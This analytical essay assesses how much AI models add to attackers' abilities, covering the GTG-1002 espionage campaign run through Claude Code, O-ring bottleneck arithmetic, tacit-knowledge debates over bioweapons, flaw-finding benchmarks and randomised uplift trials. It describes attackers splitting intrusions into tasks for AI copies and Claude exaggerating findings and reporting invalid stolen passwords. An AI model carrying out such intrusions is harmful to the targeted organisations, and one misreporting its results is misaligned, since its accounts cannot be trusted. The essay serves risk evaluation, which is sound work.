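Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation that relied heavily on such programs. The company attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

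Nearly all of the group's hacking tools were standard open-source software, and it wrote its own code mainly to connect them to Claude. In Anthropic's account, the AI added coordination, speed and scale. The attackers' system divided each operation into smaller tasks and assigned them to copies of Claude, which ran the tools, interpreted the results and decided what to do next. People chose the targets and approved the main stages. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, peaking at several operations per second. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

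Sceptics doubted both the evidence and its importance. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other victims recognise the same attack. Without them, outsiders could not check Anthropic's account, including the figure of 80 to 90 per cent. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Both companies had a stake in that argument, since Meta publishes open models and Anthropic sells closed ones.

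Other critics pointed to substitutes. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said that attackers could achieve similar efficiencies with existing frameworks and scripts. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University added that state-backed groups had used automation for years. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* pointed out that attackers could easily get ready-made software for connecting AI models to hacking tools. That software could replace the framework GTG-1002 built, but it would still need a model.

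Mitrokotsa's objection probably holds for repetitive scanning, which scripts can do as well as Claude. But a script follows steps that its programmer foresaw, and someone still has to interpret an unfamiliar network and choose the next move. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were trivial and that the new element was how much of the coordination the AI did by itself. The best existing substitute for that coordination is skilled staff, which a state espionage service already has. The AI therefore probably saved GTG-1002 staff time and let it attack more targets at once, which is a smaller gain than access to networks it could never have entered otherwise. The uplift can't be quantified because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without AI.

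Claude also had disadvantages compared with ordinary software. It exaggerated its findings, reported stolen passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its claims. It was also less secret than a scanner run on an attacker's own computer. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and notified the victims. A well-known security researcher who goes by "The Grugq" asked, as a jibe, why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. The question is relevant to the substitution test. If Anthropic's account is right, the attackers accepted the risk of exposure, which suggests they found Claude better than the alternatives, or at least wanted to find out whether it was.

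The use of common tools is weak evidence that the AI contributed little, because those tools had been available for years to everyone, including earlier AI models that could not use them as well. In *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes an Anthropic evaluation in which models attacked test networks containing dozens of computers. Earlier models had needed a custom toolkit, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke into a minority of the networks using only standard open-source tools.

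Attackers without a skilled team may gain more than GTG-1002 did. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each attacker from 0 to 100 based on the threat the attacker posed, the AI's contribution and the possible damage. GTG-1002 scored 100, although dozens of medium-risk attackers used a similar number of techniques. GTG-1002 stood out because its system let Claude chain those techniques together. Across all the accounts, an attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

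This fits the idea that AI can stand in for skill, but it doesn't measure the effect. Guru and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, designed the score themselves and say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also contains no comparison with similar attackers who lacked AI.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that criminals and lone individuals had adopted the same way of working. One politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys kept up a campaign against several victims, which the company said would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Few people working alone could have recruited such a team, so human experts were not a realistic substitute for the AI. However, Anthropic selected its most notable cases for the report, so they do not show how much a typical attacker gains.

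### Other models

Another AI model can be the closest substitute, because it can offer the same kind of interactive help. But two models with the same test score can still differ in who can use them, what they cost to run and how reliably they refuse harmful requests. An open-weight model, for example, gives an attacker more secrecy than a closed one but requires more work. The attacker also has to know about the other model and think switching is worth the trouble.

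Criminals do not always pay the advertised price of a model. In one case that Anthropic disrupted, the attackers used a stolen access key for about three weeks. Attackers also may not have access to the most capable model. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which carry extra safeguards, and all the cyber cases in its report involved other Claude models. Some misuse may have gone undetected, but comparing only the models' abilities would not have revealed this difference.

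### "It is already on the internet"

This argument is sound when, without the AI model, the attacker would still have found the public material, recognised it as correct and acted on it in time. A chemist who asks a model for a textbook fact saves a few minutes. A propagandist who wants a false story to repost gains almost nothing, because there are plenty to copy. Some laws exempt information that is already public, which is reasonable in cases like these.

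The argument fails when the attacker lacks something other than information. A novice may be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one, or to combine facts from twenty sources into a plan. An expert may know enough but need weeks to apply it, as with the newly announced software flaws. The AI may also supply labour. GTG-1002's tools were free to download, but using them against many organisations at once would have taken a team.

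Saying that information is "already on the internet" is also a claim about what a particular attacker could do, so it needs evidence. The MIT study of pandemic pathogens left the internet out of its comparison. Someone who points to a web page without checking whether the attacker could have used it also makes an incomplete comparison.

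## Complements and bottlenecks among skills

Most attacks need several skills at once, so a skill that is nearly useless by itself can be very useful to an attacker who has the others. Good instructions and a laboratory, for example, are each of little use without the other. Economists call such things complements, because having one makes the other more useful. An AI skill adds more risk when attackers already have its complements and less when they already have substitutes for it.

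### Kremer's O-ring model

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models work that consists of many tasks, all of which have to go right. The model is named after the seals in the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned at the launch temperature. Each task has its own chance of success, and multiplying these chances gives the chance that the whole product works. Kremer wanted to explain why wages and output differ so much between countries, but the same arithmetic applies to an attack with several steps. SaferAI multiplied together the chances of completing each step in its cyber models.

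Suppose an attack has five steps, four with a 0.5 chance of success each and a fifth with a 0.02 chance. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.00125, or 1 in 800. The fifth step is the bottleneck, because even if the other four were certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise only to 0.02.

An AI model now makes one of the easier steps certain to succeed. The overall chance of success doubles to 0.0025, so the model adds 0.00125. Later, an unrelated tool raises the chance of success at the bottleneck from 0.02 to 0.5. The overall chance is then 0.03125 without the model and 0.0625 with it, so the model adds 0.03125. That is 25 times as much as before, although the model itself hasn't changed.

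The ratio is 2 both before and after the tool appears, so an experiment that measured only the ratio would not detect the rise from 125 to 3,125 extra successes per 100,000 attempts.

In Kremer's model, a skill is worth most to a team that is good at everything else. A more capable group might have a 0.9 chance of success at each of the four easier steps and the same 0.02 chance at the bottleneck. Raising its chance at the bottleneck to 0.5 adds about 0.31 to its overall chance of success, compared with 0.03 for the group in the first example. Professionals may therefore gain more than anyone else from an AI skill they lack, though they gain little from one they already have.

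### The order in which skills arrive

The AI model and the tool together raise the chance of success from 0.00125 to 0.0625, an increase of 0.06125. An analyst will attribute a different share of the increase to each depending on which came first.

| Order of arrival | Added by the AI model | Added by the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | 0.00125 | 0.06 | 0.06125 |
| Tool first | 0.03125 | 0.03 | 0.06125 |

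The model accounts for 2 per cent of the increase if it came first and 51 per cent if it came second. SaferAI's method of comparing logarithms would give the model 18 per cent in either order. This divides the increase consistently, but a developer can't use it to work out how many attacks withholding the model would prevent, because that depends on whether the tool exists.

Two developers can also underestimate the total increase even if neither makes a mistake. If the model and the tool come out in the same week, and each developer tests its own product against a world without the other's, the estimates will be 0.00125 and 0.03, which add up to about half the true increase. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological weapons, Olvera similarly argues that policymakers will find it harder to track how partial capabilities interact than to track any one of them.

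A finding that a skill is harmless therefore holds only while the bottleneck lasts. A developer can write down which step it is relying on and watch for tools that make that step easier. If the model is open-weight, the developer has to consider future complements before release, because it can't tighten safeguards afterwards.

### Biology and the dispute over tacit knowledge

In biology, experts disagree about which step is the bottleneck. Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. An AI model that explains things well improves the weakest step if attackers mainly lack information. If they mainly lack practised skill, it improves a step that was already fairly easy, and adds little until they get that skill from another source.

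Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, argues from history that know-how is the main barrier to bioweapons. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she concluded that gathering the right information and experts did not guarantee success. Success also depended on how programmes organised and managed the work, and secrecy made this harder because it restricted what people could tell one another.

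*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives the example of a Soviet anthrax weapon that one institute designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had to produce. The plant received samples and extensive protocols but took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the protocol to local equipment and conditions took another three years of experiments, and the result differed from the original design.

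Experts in civilian biology had similar trouble. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that leading virologists at a new Soviet facility needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. Veterans of the American programme, which started from nothing, told her they had needed about two decades. She also says that expertise with one disease agent is little help with another, so a group that fails with one agent and switches to another has to start again.

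One of her interviews resembles the O-ring calculation. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know or obtain, and he ended by saying it was not so simple. American veterans gave the same two answers.

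The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors and microbiologists, but when it sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop, nobody was harmed. Olvera describes failures in the choice of strain, the preparation and the equipment for spreading it, so correcting only one of them would not have been enough for the attack to succeed.

Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI changes much for novices. They can't tell whether a model's advice is right, and even correct advice doesn't give them laboratory skills or the judgement to adapt a protocol to local conditions. Some of the necessary knowledge is also spread across a team, so no single member has all of it.

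In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments should stop relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. As summarised in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, Brent and McKelvey break tacit knowledge into separate capabilities, such as obtaining materials or choosing between alternatives, and argue that a model can give guidance on each in words.

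Brent and McKelvey cite Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb in 2011, as historical evidence. Breivik had no scientific training. He learned from online sources, solved problems as they arose and kept detailed notes. Brent and McKelvey consider the work he described more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. They also held dialogues about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, their test case for other viruses, with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They judged the models' guidance accurate.

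The dialogues are good evidence that the models could put the steps into words, but not that a novice could have followed them. Researchers can find that out only by watching novices work in a laboratory, as in the trial that *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes. Breivik's case shows that a determined amateur can get through a long technical project with written help. But he worked with chemicals, and Ouagrham-Gormley expects trouble mainly because living organisms behave unpredictably. We also can't tell from one success how many people try and fail.

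Her evidence has gaps too. The programmes she studied had no AI models to answer questions, and the state programmes aimed to produce weapons on a military scale, which is harder than preparing a small attack. Few states succeeded, but difficulty may not be the only reason. Cross and Carus (2025) weigh technology against other influences on whether states adopt biological weapons, including military usefulness and bureaucratic factors. A state that saw little use for the weapons might have given up on a problem it could have solved. In a comment on Olvera's essay, a reader who had worked with DNA said it slightly exaggerated the skill needed and blamed Aum Shinrikyo's failure on "freakish incompetence".

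The two sides agree more about experts than about novices. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems in their experiments, though the experts would still have to test the solutions. Brent and McKelvey criticize existing benchmarks for overlooking the help AI gives to people who are already skilled. An expert who needs help with one unfamiliar stage is like the capable group in the O-ring example.

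Tacit knowledge may also stop being a bottleneck. Olvera thinks it is a real barrier today, but reports that even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to weaken it eventually. If that happens, models that only explain things will become more dangerous even if their explanations don't improve. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, wrote that experts who counted on tacit knowledge as a barrier had been right so far, but that this reassurance had been "crumbling" since 2025.

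Outsiders probably can't put numbers on the steps. According to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, key evidence about attackers' technical bottlenecks is confidential, and testing is often too dangerous. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no detailed model or study tracing the whole chain from access to information to harm. It concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet, but it predates the models that led several companies to add safeguards in 2025.

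### Finding a software flaw and exploiting it

Some steps of a computer attack are easier to measure than others. An attacker has to find a flaw, build a working exploit for it, and deliver the exploit to a target that still has the flaw. A model can be excellent at one step and poor at the next. Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024) used phases of attack and types of attacker to break down the question of whether AI helps hackers.

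In June 2026 Semgrep, a company that sells software for finding flaws in code, tested how well several models find a common flaw in web applications called an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. An application with this flaw shows a record to anyone who supplies the record's ID number, without checking whether they are allowed to see it. Semgrep scored the models with F1, which combines the share of reported flaws that are real with the share of real flaws that the model reports, and is low if either share is low.

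Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reported that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 39 per cent at finding flaws with only a prompt, at about $0.17 per flaw found. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37 per cent with Opus 4.6 and 28 per cent with the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. These results suggest that closed models add little to what anyone can download for finding flaws, but finding flaws is only part of an attack.

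Drew Dennison, Semgrep's co-founder and chief technology officer, told SC Media that detection "was never the party trick" of Anthropic's Mythos. He said Mythos stood out because it could turn a suspected flaw into a working exploit, which no open-weight model came close to doing.

When Semgrep later tested Mythos on the same kind of flaw, Mythos found 14 per cent of the IDORs and came 15th out of 17 configurations, while GLM 5.2 found 16 per cent (*We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, 2026). Judging cyber risk by this test would have ranked Mythos, which is famous for its exploits, below GLM 5.2, which is free to download. The comparison was uneven because Mythos ran inside Anthropic's own scanning software, which looks for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep used a different method to match Mythos's findings to the known flaws.

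A model can also improve at one step and not at another. When Zhipu AI released GLM 5.3 in August, it claimed that the model more than doubled its predecessor's results on exploitation benchmarks. But in Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026), the detection score fell slightly, from 27 per cent for GLM 5.2 to 24 per cent for GLM 5.3. If Zhipu AI's claim is right, anyone who tracked only detection would have seen no increase in risk, even though exploitation, the step Dennison considered decisive, was getting easier.

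His warning applies less to IDORs than to other flaws. A logged-in user can exploit a simple IDOR by changing a number in a request, so finding the flaw is most of the work. Writing an exploit for a browser or an operating system used to take weeks, and a better detector is much less useful by itself for those targets. Semgrep also gave the models the applications' source code, which attackers have for open-source software but usually not for a company's private systems.

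The largest differences in the June test came from a complement to the model: its harness, the software that chooses what the model sees and directs its work. Semgrep's own harness lists the places where an application accepts requests and points the model at them. GPT-5.5 scored 61 per cent inside this harness and 20 per cent outside it, while Opus 4.8 scored 53 and 28 per cent. Semgrep sells the harness, so it has an interest in this result, but the result fits the case of GTG-1002, the espionage group whose custom framework let Claude chain ordinary tools together. A model that looks harmless when tested with a plain prompt may be much more useful to an attacker with a good harness.

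The exact scores are less reliable than these differences. Semgrep described the June test as "one task, one dataset, one run". In its August results, GLM 5.2 scored 27 per cent, behind Opus 4.7 at 36 per cent but ahead of Opus 4.8.

### Retries, alternative routes and compensation

Kremer assumed that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one. But attackers can sometimes make up for low skill by trying repeatedly. If each try at the bottleneck has a 0.02 chance of success and the tries are independent, 35 tries give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. That is about the same as the chance from one try with the tool that raised the bottleneck to 0.5.

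Cheap software makes such repetition practical. Security Boulevard's *Are There IDORs Lurking in Your Code?* (2026) cites a study led by Sean Heelan in which a language model found a critical flaw in an operating system's core in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate, 20 runs would have an 81 per cent chance of finding it at least once. But many of the other runs reported flaws that didn't exist, so the attacker would need a way to pick out the real one. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* contrasts Kremer's kind of work with "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers are as good as one excellent worker. Searching for flaws is closer to a foolproof job when someone can check the results easily.

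Retries help much less when every attempt fails for the same reason. In Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), five models each scanned one difficult application five times, and all five missed the same 19 of its 27 known IDORs. Together they found eight, only one more than the best model found alone. Many of the missed flaws had the same structure as ones the models had caught, but appeared in less familiar parts of an application. Dennison advises that a cheap model run ten times can beat an expensive one run once, but this approach would not have helped with those 19.

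How much a failed step sets an attacker back also depends on where it comes in the sequence. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. A mistake at the end would have wasted all the earlier work. In a cyberattack, repeating a search for flaws costs a few dollars, while an exploit that fails against a live target may alert the defenders. In a biological weapons programme, contamination at a late stage can destroy months of work, and every new attempt gives the authorities another chance to notice.

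Attackers may also have another way past the bottleneck. If the first method has a 0.02 chance of success and an independent second method has a 0.3 chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.98 × 0.7), or about 0.31. The bottleneck then hardly matters, even though the first method is no easier. Criminals who can't write an exploit may be able to buy one or trick an employee into revealing a password. Outsourcing and automation could have a similar effect in biology, although Olvera points out that some steps involve work that no legitimate laboratory would perform.

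A skill can also make up for weakness elsewhere. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of dangerous knowledge in AI models, responds to the objection that equipment and materials are the real bottleneck in biology. It argues that some knowledge helps people get past those obstacles, and that automation and outsourcing may remove them anyway. In the five-step example, if the AI model that makes one easy step certain also raises the chance of success at the bottleneck from 0.02 to 0.04, it adds 0.00375 to the overall chance of success, three times as much as if it improved only the easy step.

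Multiplying the average chances of success at each step can greatly underestimate the overall chance when the same people are good at every step. Suppose half of all groups have a 0.9 chance at each of five steps and the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average chance at every step is 0.5, and multiplying these averages gives an overall chance of 0.03. The true average is about 0.30, because the capable groups succeed 59 per cent of the time and the others almost never do. Kremer's theory predicts this pattern, since it implies that skilled people end up working together.

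## What controlled experiments have measured

An uplift trial measures what an AI system adds to people's ability to do a task. Researchers recruit participants who resemble the attackers they have in mind and randomly assign them to do the same task either with the AI system or without it, as a control group. Random assignment should make the groups similar in skill and motivation, so a difference in results that is too large to be luck is probably due to the AI.

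The control group's tools are the trial's baseline. If the control group has a search engine and online videos, the trial measures what AI adds to those tools.

Not every report of "uplift" comes from such a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND uses the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for changes in performance between model versions, which researchers can measure without human participants.

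### Written plans: the trials of 2024 and 2025

RAND's and OpenAI's biology trials of early 2024 found no significant advantage for people with a language model over people with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) classes both as tests of written planning and information retrieval, so neither directly measured laboratory work. Vaccaro and colleagues also count OpenAI's trial among those with too few participants to detect a real effect reliably. The two trials were therefore weak evidence that even the models of the time added nothing.

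In 2025 Anthropic tested, without laboratory work, how much its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models helped novices with acquiring biological weapons. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that these trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They add that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In groups that small, one unusually able person can change the average a great deal. A company may still reasonably add safeguards based on a result that is too uncertain to settle a scientific question.

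### Novices at the computer

Zhang and colleagues, who mostly worked at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems. Participants did all the work on computers and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those in the AI condition could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Claude Opus 4. Those in the comparison condition had the ordinary internet without AI.

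Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which made up six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with AI and without it, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. Another 47 participants, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer design and coding tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each person in this group to work with AI or without it.

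| Task set | Average score without AI | Average score with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| DNA design on a computer | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Zhang and colleagues report that, overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also report that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is only about 3.4 times. The 4.16 figure is probably a ratio of odds. Accuracy of 5 per cent means 1 right answer for every 19 wrong ones, and 17 per cent means about 1 for every 5, so the odds rose roughly fourfold. The effect is still large, but using 4.16 in a risk calculation as a ratio of success rates would overstate it.

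The long-form virology problem was the only set on which AI did not help. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and the researchers think this changed the task from searching for information to reading it. If they are right, the paper was a good enough substitute for the AI to remove its benefit. However, missing instructions and some model refusals also affected the result.

On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts without it. One was virology troubleshooting, where experts scored 22.2 per cent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 comparisons between AI models and people and judged existing methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure such differences reliably.

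Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 per cent and novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent, so many participants would have done better by copying a good model's answer. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Measured uplift could therefore rise as people learn when to trust a model, even if the model stays the same.

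### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial, by Hong and colleagues, took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The research organisation Active Site conducted it. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies. Hong and colleagues say the funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician's program then assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the AI group. Both groups worked in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

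The internet group could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube. Firewalls blocked AI models and AI-written search summaries. Participants could read forums but could not post on them, and nobody could email or message for help. The AI group had the same resources and could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

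The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

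Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

AI seemed to help most with growing cells. The AI group had a success rate of 68.8 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, and those who succeeded with AI finished about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because the people who dropped out of one group may have differed from those who dropped out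 of the other. The researchers also tested several tasks without correcting for the higher chance that one of them would look significant by luck.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues looked for other ways to detect an effect. After seeing the results, they combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) The model gives about an 85 per cent probability that AI helps at all. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task in a project would overstate the effect, since their estimate from the same model for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32.

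The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group had got that far. This analysis and the combined estimate use data from the same 153 people, so neither independently confirms the other. Both are consistent with AI giving a modest benefit, with too few people finishing the tasks to show it clearly.

Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. In the AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

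The results also raise doubts about the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge stops novices from doing laboratory work. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. But the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, so it did not test whether a novice could obtain them or carry out a whole project alone.

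### How much of the failure was bad advice

Hong and colleagues' result could mean that novices lacked practical skill or that the models gave them poor help. In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, in which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans studied the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task, where participants first had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

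Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41 per cent) did. The original analysis implied a rate of 21 per cent because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, although many had requested several, of which only some were right. It therefore suggested that 44 people had failed at the lab work.

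The 41 per cent may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who chose the right materials were perhaps also more careful at the bench. But the notebooks are good evidence that a lack of hand skills was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and expect that a new trial could find more uplift. However, better advice in a reconstructed conversation does not show that a novice would succeed in a laboratory. Shortly before, SecureBio's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, had called lack of laboratory experience a weak defence.

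### A trial with another model as the control

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial that used an existing AI model as the control. The report accompanied the release of Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. They had no scientific or technical education and did not know which model they were using. They spent five hours writing a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus, without access to a laboratory. An expert then scored each plan against 14 criteria.

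The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection AI acknowledged the small sample and the outlier, but concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because no group worked without AI. The many zeros also don't show that success is rare. If one person in a group of ten novices scores above zero, the true share of novices who would do so could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The result is some evidence that Beam is not far more helpful than Kimi K3, but the company does not say whether it assigned people to the models at random.

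### Computer security

Published trials are harder to find in computer security. Some exist or are under way, since *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites interviews with 16 specialists who have run uplift trials in fields including cybersecurity. Much of the public evidence comes from capture-the-flag competitions, in which participants break into practice systems to find hidden text. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), which uses data from one such competition, says it is still unclear how much language models improve people's performance on security tasks.

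*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes how people worked with AI at an in-person competition. Skilled participants gave the models more technical detail and got better results, while novices' vague requests led to errors and failures. This fits the suggestion that capable attackers gain from AI, but skilled people would also have done better than novices without it. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares the results of a novice using AI with those of people who attempted a national competition. This shows what a novice can achieve with AI, but measuring how much the AI added would require a comparison with similar novices working without it.

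Security tasks are well suited to uplift trials. A computer can check whether an attack on a practice system succeeded, and nobody needs a laboratory, so large trials would cost much less than in biology. Their results could replace some of the expert guesses that SaferAI's cyber estimates rely on.

### Why the results differ

Zhang and colleagues found a large effect and Hong and colleagues did not. Participants in both trials used leading models from mid-2025, so newer models can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is how the trials measured success. Zhang and colleagues scored individual answers and designs, so help with any one of them could raise the average. Hong and colleagues counted a laboratory participant as successful only after the participant completed three tasks that each took days, and one error could undo the benefit of many correct answers.

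*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both trials, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, but the results on DNA tasks complicate this. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, AI raised the average score on a DNA design task from 17 to 78 per cent, but many of Hong and colleagues' participants made a wrong choice on the part of the DNA task that they could do on a computer. Zhang and colleagues' participants could program, which may explain the difference. They could have a model write a program and then check its output, whereas a novice who just asks for an answer has no easy way to spot a mistake. Neither trial tested this explanation.

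What people already know can also raise or lower how much AI helps them. Novices have the most to learn, but Hong and colleagues argue that experts can ask better questions and reject wrong answers. Their trial found no sign that prior experience in biology changed AI's effect on participants' success at growing cells. Nearly all the participants were beginners, though, so the result is weak evidence about trained scientists, who would need a separate trial.

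Trials also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, and the results appeared six months later. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, models tested alone averaged 41 per cent on the test about human pathogens. In 2026, 13 open-weight models scored between 48 and 61 per cent on a version of that test run by Reflection AI. The two versions may differ in difficulty, but the comparison suggests that by then anyone could download a model with at least as much knowledge as those in the trials.

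Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a formula fitted to earlier trials to estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. They would repeat the human trial only when the estimate is worrying, which would save months. But the formula would need many comparable trials, and so far there are only a few, which use different tasks. Such an estimate could also be badly wrong, as the gap between test scores and laboratory results in 2025 shows.

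### What a null result excludes

A null result, or one with no statistically significant difference, can mean that AI had no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Far fewer people finished, so the trial lost much of its power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

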